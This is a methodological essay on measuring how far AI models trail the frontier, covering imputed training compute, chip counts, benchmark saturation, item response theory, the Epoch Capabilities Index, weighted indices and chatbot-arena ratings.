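A cost statement must first be converted to chip-hours by dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip. The chip-hours then convert to operations in the usual way. For example, $30 million at $2 an hour buys 15 million hours on H100s, which yield 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But companies rarely give a figure as definite as $30 million. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold difference. Companies also tend not to say whether the cost includes failed runs or only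 the final one.

### Estimates from test scores

When a developer reveals neither hardware nor cost, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test results. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a high score is evidence of a large training run. This estimate is called imputed compute.

Epoch AI first collects the scores of models with known compute and fits a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, for each benchmark. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. A standard curve of this kind is

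s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where s is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x turns a score into an estimate of compute:

x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

For example, if m = 25 and k = 2, a score of 50% implies 10^25 FLOP and a score of 60% implies 1.6 × 10^25. The curve is flatter near the top, so small differences in score change the estimate more. A score of 90% implies 1.3 × 10^26 and 95% implies 3.0 × 10^26. A few lucky answers or leaked questions could easily raise a score from 90% to 95%, which would more than double the estimate.

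Epoch AI fits the curves only to models that score higher for their compute than a curve fitted to Meta's Llama 3 models alone. The closed models were probably at least as compute-efficient as Llama 3, so including less efficient older models would make the estimates of their compute too high. For each closed model, Epoch AI then takes the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks, which reduces the effect of any one odd result.

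Epoch AI ran a leave-one-out test to see how well this works. It removed a model with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated that model's compute from its scores.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
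| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

Epoch AI also left out the whole Llama 3 family. Across all the tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error in the table is for DeepSeek-V2, whose mixture-of-experts design got more capability from each operation than most models of its time. Because the method uses only scores, it overestimates the training compute of efficient models.

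The factor of 2.2 may be optimistic for the largest closed models. No model in the test had used more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so any higher estimate extends the curve beyond the tested range. The estimates are also less reliable for newer models. Epoch AI chose not to impute compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because training methods had improved since the release of the models behind the curves, so the result would probably have been too high.

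Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models. These models do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without a matching increase in training compute, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would greatly overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI lists no figure for o1 and o3. It says only that they probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI had enough chips and presumably built them on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. Most frontier models are now reasoning models, so the only score-based method with a measured error rate does not apply to them.

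When better evidence is lacking, estimates rely on analogy with other models. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP partly because it was almost certainly a larger run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute Epoch AI had imputed from test scores. It labels the estimate speculative. McCandlish later stated that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes the estimate look rather high for a 2025 model but doesn't rule it out.

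### When the ratio repeats the score gap

A compute ratio and a score gap can't support each other when the leader's compute is imputed from its score, though people often cite them together as if they did. Suppose a follower publishes a training compute of 10^25 FLOP and scores 50% on a test, while a leader that publishes no compute figure scores 60%. The illustrative curve above puts the leader at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the ratio at 0.63. The leader may really have used 10^26 FLOP inefficiently, or 8 × 10^24 very efficiently, but the calculated ratio would still be 0.63 because it uses only the leader's score. Reporting that the follower is behind on compute as well as on tests therefore counts the same evidence twice.

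Epoch AI imputed the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Benchmark scores also contributed to its estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the ratio of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 405B has a partly imputed denominator, even though Meta documented Llama's own compute well. The comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-4 is sounder because GPT-4's figure is based on hardware and Kimi K2.5's on its size and token count. Kimi K2.5's higher score with less compute is therefore a real finding.

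Scores also influence which models get onto the list. Epoch AI reviewed the releases of companies with enough hardware for large runs, but it looked for lesser-known developers mainly by checking leaderboards for high scores. It could therefore miss a little-known developer that used a lot of compute to train a model that scored poorly.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Imputation places every model on the same curve, so it doesn't show which ones were unusually efficient or wasteful. GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, may have been wasteful. If its scores were low for its size, a compute estimate based on them will be too low.

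According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Yet Epoch AI's figures are 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which it imputed, and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which it calls speculative. Both are much too uncertain for the 3% higher figure for GPT-5 to be evidence that OpenAI's training runs were still growing.

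A commenter on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimated that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times the compute of a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The result, 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, is five to nine times Epoch AI's figure. It would mean GPT-5 used between a ninth and a fifth of GPT-4.5's compute, whereas Epoch AI's figures make the two equal. This is only an outsider's estimate, but it fits Epoch AI's claim about GPT-5 better than Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 does.

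The claim also covers only the final training run. Counting experiments, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because the company's spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Grok 4 and the runs of 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 14 months after its release. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 by then. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have done larger runs that outsiders couldn't document. McCandlish's statement suggests that a company could stay at the frontier with smaller runs, while the New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra, if correct, would be a new record.

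Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that its underlying database includes only publicly known models, often adds them some time after training, and lacks compute values for some of them. Of 70 notable base models from 2023, 44 had a compute value. A compute record drawn from such data favours companies that talk publicly about their hardware, such as xAI.

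The size of xAI's largest run was disputed. In 2025 Transformer reported suggestions that the company had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but called them dubious and noted other estimates closer to 10^26. Kimi K2.5's compute ratio is 0.058 if the run used 10^26 FLOP and 0.006 if it used 10^27. Using Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the ratio is 0.012.

Several outside guesses for the largest models of 2026 also come to about 10^27. One of them, the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a run on 200,000 H100s, starts from electricity. Leading companies had roughly 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity each in late 2025. If one of them gave 300 megawatts to a single run, and each H100 with its share of the server and cooling needed 1.5 kilowatts, it could use 200,000 chips. With 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and three months of training, that gives

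200,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The model also has to be big enough to use this much compute well. If the best balance is about 120 tokens per active parameter, which is another guess, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need 1.2 trillion active parameters and about 140 trillion tokens. That is about 38 times as many parameters and nearly 5 times as many tokens as for Kimi K2.5. Such a model is possible, but Josh You of Epoch AI had told Transformer that he expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. The Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is the best candidate for a newer record than Grok 4's, because it is at least a press report about a particular model.

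### What an error does to the result

If the true frontier compute is f times the estimate, the true ratio is the calculated ratio divided by f. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the lag changes by 12 × log(f) / log(5) months. The table shows the effect on a model with an estimated ratio of 0.1, using the average error and the upper end of the interval from Epoch AI's leave-one-out test.

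| True size of the largest run | Compute ratio | Months behind in compute |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the estimate | 0.50 | 5 |
| Estimate ÷ 2.2 | 0.22 | 11 |
| As estimated | 0.10 | 17 |
| Estimate × 2.2 | 0.045 | 23 |
| Five times the estimate | 0.02 | 29 |

An error of 2.2× in imputed compute shifts the estimated lag by six months, and an error of 5× shifts it by a year, whatever the original ratio. A six-month error matters little for a model with a hundredth of the leader's compute, which is about 34 months behind, but it could reverse the order of the two if the model has half the leader's compute. Six months is also more than the four months by which the best open-weight models trailed the frontier on the ECI in early 2026, so imputed compute is too imprecise for measuring gaps of that size.

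### Counting chips instead

Some researchers estimate how much hardware each company has, which is harder to hide than the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for the hardware of five developers at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
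| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis, because the company disclosed its total electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each year's added power among Nvidia's chip types in proportion to that year's sales, then converts watts to chips. It checks the result against an estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and rental prices. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million chips, but differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

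Anthropic's figure is less certain. It relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, and uses a wider range for Anthropic's power than for OpenAI's.

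These errors are small compared with those in estimates of single runs, but a chip count covers everything a company does. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments. A very high upper bound for a single OpenAI run is about 10^28 FLOP, some twenty times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. This assumes that OpenAI used all the chips it had at the end of 2025 for one three-month run at 40% utilisation.

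Spending has the same weakness. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so that quarter's spending would have paid for around 70 such runs.

Chip counts help us judge which developers had the capacity for a very large training run, but we can't tell from them who carried one out. SpaceXAI had the fewest chips of the five developers at the end of 2025, yet it trained Grok 4, the model with the largest known run.

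## Score gaps on benchmarks and combined indices

Outsiders can only guess at the training compute of most frontier models, but they can test any released model. The simplest score gap is the difference in percentage points on one benchmark.

The same gap in points can represent different distances between models. Improving from 50% to 55% and improving from 94% to 99% are both five-point gains, but the first reduces failures from 50 questions in a hundred to 45, while the second reduces them from six to one. The first gain multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.2, and the second multiplies them by about 6.3.

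| Improvement | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 94% to 99% | 15.7 | 99 | 6.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the odds counts as the same distance, the second gain is about nine times as large as the first.

Sometimes the last few points are out of reach because the answer key contains mistakes. In an extreme case reported in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers. A perfect model could therefore expect to score only about 57%, and a model that scored 50% was close to the maximum.

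### Tests that are too easy or too hard

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026 and found it was probably the most capable open-weight model then available. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with several other models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release. The table gives scores in percent with standard errors. The last column is Mythos Preview's odds of success divided by GLM-5.2's.

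| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 35.8 | 4.9 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (cybersecurity) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 26.3 | 2.9 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 38.4 | 5.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
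| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.7 ± 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | −2.8 | 0.4 |

SMT 2025 has 58 high-school problems based on the Stanford Math Tournament. On PortBench, models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. GLM-5.2 had caught up with Mythos Preview on SMT 2025 but was about half as good on PortBench.

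GLM-5.2's 2.8-point lead on SMT 2025 is very weak evidence, because it amounts to less than two problems and the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The PortBench gap is more than seven times its standard error. Using GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sells to anyone, as the frontier instead of Mythos Preview would barely change that gap, since GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

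The SMT scores don't show that the two models are equally good at mathematics, either. Both solve nearly every problem, so the test is saturated, and a difference between them could only appear on harder problems. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measures saturation by the standard deviation of scores among models of the same period. As the standard deviation approaches zero, the test stops distinguishing the models. Among the five models CAISI tested, it is 1.6 points on SMT 2025 and 18 on PortBench.

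Converting a saturated test's scores to odds doesn't make the gaps between models more reliable. Mythos Preview's lead has an odds ratio of 2.8 on both OTIS AIME 2025 and SWE-Bench Verified. The SWE-Bench lead is almost six times its standard error, but the OTIS lead is only about a quarter of one problem on a 30-problem test, slightly less than its standard error.

Tests can also be too hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 was much more capable. This floor effect matters most for models far behind the frontier. If the best model scores 20% on a new test, a model that can almost solve some of the problems and one that is nowhere near solving any are both 20 points behind. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%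 on average, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than guessing.

### How much information a question carries

Suppose a developer improves a model so that its log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise by a small amount d on every question. Its chance of success on a question then rises by about d × p(1 − p), where p is the chance before the improvement. The table shows the effect when d is 0.2.

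| Chance before | p(1 − p) | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 23.4% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 55.0% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 83.0% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.2% |

The same improvement adds five points on questions of medium difficulty and only 0.2 on questions that the model nearly always passes or fails.

Luck also matters less at the extremes, which partly makes up for this. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the result on one question is also p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in a question as the square of its sensitivity to ability, divided by this variance:

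information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

About 25 questions that a model passes 99% of the time therefore provide as much information about its ability as one question that it passes half the time.

The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off in test design. If all the questions are about equally difficult, the test is very sensitive, but only to models near that level. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the test covers more models, but only a few questions are at the right level for any one model, so the results are noisier.

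A plain average gives a saturated test as much weight as any other. Over all nine tests in CAISI's table, GLM-5.2 is 13.9 points behind Mythos Preview on average. Without the four tests on which both models score above 90%, it is 24.7 points behind. A developer could therefore make its model look closer to the frontier by adding easy tests to the average.

### Putting different tests on one scale

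Psychologists developed item response theory (IRT) to compare students who had taken different exams. CAISI uses its simplest form, in which each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability θ equals a question's difficulty δ has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The difference θ − δ is the log-odds of a correct answer, so adding one unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every question.

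The models' abilities and the questions' difficulties are both unknown beforehand, so a program estimates them together. It starts with rough values, predicts each model's chance of answering each question correctly, and adjusts all the values until the predictions fit the actual results as well as possible. Questions that strong models fail get high difficulties, and models that answer those questions correctly get high abilities.

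This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Here is an invented example, in which all the questions within a test are equally difficult:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model from 2023 | 50% | Not tested |
| Model from 2025 | 90% | 20% |
| Model from 2026 | Not tested | 70% |

On the old test, the 2025 model's odds of a correct answer are 9 times those of the 2023 model. On the new test, the 2026 model's odds are 9.3 times those of the 2025 model. Multiplying these ratios gives the 2026 model 84 times the 2023 model's odds on any given question. The fit also predicts the missing scores, about 3% for the 2023 model on the new test and about 99% for the 2026 model on the old one.

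CAISI rescales these scores so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in odds. On this scale, the 2026 model in the example is 770 points above the 2023 model. A model 400 points behind the leader solves 9% of the tasks that the leader solves half the time, but 91% of those that the leader solves 99% of the time. The same gap in ability can therefore appear as 41 percentage points on one test and 8 on another.

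The example also shows a weakness, because the whole comparison depends on the 2025 model. If that model had seen some of the old test's questions in training and scored 95% instead of 90%, the 2026 model would appear 130 points further ahead of the 2023 model. Real fits have many links, so an error in one matters less. CAISI's overall fit covers 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including older ones such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and places GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2. A separate fit for cybersecurity places GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

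IRT can also save testing time. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro only some of the CTF Archive challenges and used IRT to estimate its score on the full set as 32%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that 1–3% of a set of more than 5,000 questions was enough to predict models' results on the whole set.

More elaborate versions of IRT give each question a second number, its discrimination, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can then receive different ability estimates, if they miss questions with different discrimination. This can't happen in CAISI's version when both models were given the same questions, because only the number of correct answers counts. Each version depends on a judgment about what makes one model more capable than another.

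### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Results on individual questions are unavailable for many tests, so the ECI uses whole benchmark scores:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. With a steep slope, scores rise quickly as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

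| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Two models with ECIs of 145 and 150 would be 10 percentage points apart on WeirdML and 24 points apart on ARC-AGI. A gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing how steeply scores on that test rise with ECI.

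Epoch AI currently fits its index, the ECI, to 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. It rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest possible score as 1. For example, a raw score of 62.5% on a four-option test becomes 50%. If Epoch AI has tested a model at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, it takes the best score on each benchmark. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so the index also keeps old ones such as GSM8K and MMLU. These no longer separate frontier models, but they link early models to later ones.

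The fit produces a range of plausible values for each model. The ECI is the mean of those values, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so comparing the ECI with compute is not circular.

The equation doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Epoch AI sets both by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water define the Celsius scale. Under the current method, these two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI's data from spring 2026 still gave GPT-5 an interval, so those intervals must come from an earlier method.

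In the same data, Kimi K2.6 has an ECI of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, has an ECI of 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the models are equally capable. Both intervals extend about 3 points below the estimate and 8 points above it, as do many others near the top of the scale, which suggests that strong models share much of the uncertainty. An error that raised both scores by the same amount would leave the 6.6-point gap unchanged.

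Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, new results can change the values of old models. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, o3's ECI in Epoch AI's data rose from about 144 to 147.3, and Grok 4's rose from 145.8 to 147.4. GPT-5 stayed at 150 by definition, so o3's distance from it fell from about 6 points to less than 3 without any change to either model. Part of the shift may come from a change in how Epoch AI combines a model's settings. A gap is only meaningful if both values come from the same fit.

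A gap in ECI points is harder to interpret in practical terms. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this equality comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. This objection matters little when comparing two models released in the same month with similar scores, but it is more serious when comparing the open-weight gap of 2023 with that of 2026, because those gaps lie on different parts of the scale.

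ECI points are easier to interpret when converted into task length. METR, a research organisation, measures how long the tasks that models can complete would take people. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this length. By that conversion, the average open-weight gap of 8 points in early 2026 means that the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight ones could. However, Epoch AI now includes METR's results among the ECI's benchmarks, so the two measures are no longer independent.

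### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines benchmarks more simply than the ECI does. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version of its Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The company weights each category at 25% and also sets the weights within categories. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, counts for 15% of the total and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%. In the ECI, a test's influence depends instead on its fitted difficulty and slope.

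One of the nine tests, AA-Briefcase, produces a rating instead of a percentage, based on comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the whole index, unless the limits reduce it.

Anyone can recalculate an average and see which test produced a gap. Artificial Analysis also runs all models under the same conditions, while the ECI combines Epoch AI's own tests with results from other leaderboards and developers. But an average has no built-in way to compare models that were run on different tests. Artificial Analysis has to replace tests when they saturate, and each replacement starts a new scale.

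In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of its index, which dropped the saturated test IFBench and replaced three others with harder versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46 on it. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had scored 48 on version 4.0, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The newer model was not worse, since its ECI was 3 points higher. Open-weight models were 9 points behind the best available model on version 4.0 and 12 points behind on version 4.1, but because the tests changed, we can't conclude from these scores that they fell further behind.

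Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one continuous scale. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose a few benchmarks for each, set the best result in the era to 100 and average the rescaled scores. The best open model was 35.8 points behind at the start of the first era and 12.1 at the start of the second. Using tests that people cared about at the time is sensible and largely avoids saturation. But the two gaps come from different tests and different definitions of 100, so some of the apparent narrowing may be due to the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that they prefer working with Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite.

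### Whether one number is enough

A single index works best if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds that they largely do. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means they rank the models identically. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields.

These correlations probably overstate how consistently benchmarks measure distance from the frontier. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart come out in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlation. To judge how far behind a new model is, people usually compare it with models only a few months older, and the order of those is more likely to differ between tests.

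Principal component analysis is another way to check. It finds the combination of tests that accounts for the most variation in scores, then a second combination that accounts for the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component gives every major benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half the variation. The second is only borderline significant. Models that rank high on it are good at long tasks with tools but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all Claude models.

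Krakauer finds signs that a single number has become less adequate for summarizing model performance. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The groups contained only eight and four models respectively, so this is weak evidence. *ADELE technical blog* cites two earlier studies that disagree, one that found three underlying abilities in language models and another that found only one.

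*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) rebuilds the ECI to give each model four ability scores instead of one, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the single-ability version did. But the data included groups of people as well as models, and people do well on puzzles that are hard for models, so the improvement may be smaller for models alone.

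Estimating four abilities also requires more data than anyone has. Only 6% of possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. To get a stable result, the group had to add assumptions, including that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before. This assumption is awkward because it partly determines the gaps between models that the study is meant to measure. Even with the assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently, although the results for frontier models agreed.

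For now, reporting a single number plus separate results for each field seems the best compromise. Even among the unsaturated tests in CAISI's table, the odds ratio between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 ranges from 1.7 on FrontierScience to 5.6 on PortBench. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but weaker elsewhere. These versions can't show whether mathematics is advancing faster than software, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

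### Too few models

Psychologists usually apply IRT to large numbers of people who answer relatively few questions, whereas AI researchers have few models and a great many questions. The models' abilities may also cluster instead of spreading out evenly. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six widely used benchmarks, with three versions of IRT and four estimation tools. The classical tools could become too slow or demanding for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or abilities were unevenly distributed.

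CAISI's fit, with 35 models, is open to this criticism. Even if all 35 had attempted a question and about half had passed, the standard error of its difficulty would be about 59 points on CAISI's scale. If 34 had passed, it would be about 176 points. The estimates of the models' abilities are less affected, because each depends on hundreds of questions whose errors partly cancel out. CAISI also estimates only the difficulty of each question, which takes less data than estimating discrimination as well. These are reasons to trust large gaps between models more than the order of two models with similar scores.

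*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used a larger sample, with answers from 192 models. The ECI avoids the problem in another way, since its 264 models far outnumber its 59 benchmarks. But treating a benchmark as a single item has a drawback, as Ho and colleagues explain. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. The ECI includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Each of these closely related pairs probably has more influence than one larger test would.

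### The choice of tests

Every index depends on which tests someone chose, even if a program calculates the weights. The average gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 is 31.1 points on CAISI's two cybersecurity tests, 26.4 on the software tests, 5.0 on the science tests and 0.1 on the mathematics tests. The overall gap is 15.6 points if each field has equal weight and 13.9 if each test does. Someone interested mainly in software could reasonably report a gap almost twice as large.

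Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Developers may report only their most flattering results, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. It acknowledges that developers can still train models to do well on particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the Epoch Capabilities Index understates the gap between open and closed models.

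### Models without a value

Some models never get an index value. For the ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling, because scores outside that range carry little information. A weak model tested only on the newest benchmarks can therefore have many scores but no ECI, if nearly all of them are close to zero. Epoch AI also concentrates on models that might be at the frontier. Its spring 2026 data has no ECI for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that Google released in April.

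Coverage is worse just after an index changes. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) checked 110 models from an online gallery in early November 2026, soon after Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0. Only 15 had a total score on the new version, and 23 had no page on the company's site. For a model without a total score, the best substitute is usually to report its gap to a frontier model separately on each of a few tests that have scores for both, leaving out tests where either model scores near the floor or the ceiling.

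## Rank and rating in the chatbot arena

The chatbot arena compares models by people's preferences, whereas benchmarks need somebody to decide in advance what counts as a right answer. Visitors to its website type whatever they like, read replies from two models whose names they can't see, and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. The site then reveals the names, and it doesn't count any vote cast after the visitor has seen them. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena.

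### From votes to ratings

Many people still call the ratings Elo scores, after the chess system that the site used at first. It switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, according to University of Michigan Engineering (2025). This model gives each competitor a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A program then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. The idea is the same as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question.

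| Rating lead | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

Even with a lead of 50 points, the better model loses about three times in seven.

The fit can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, if both have been compared with a third. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. This works only if preferences are reasonably consistent. A model that writes well but codes badly has no single level of strength, so its rating depends on how many visitors ask for code.

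### Three ways to be behind

People use arena results to report a model's rank at release, the gap between its rating and the leader's at release, or the number of months since a leading model first had the same rating. These measures can give very different impressions of the same model.

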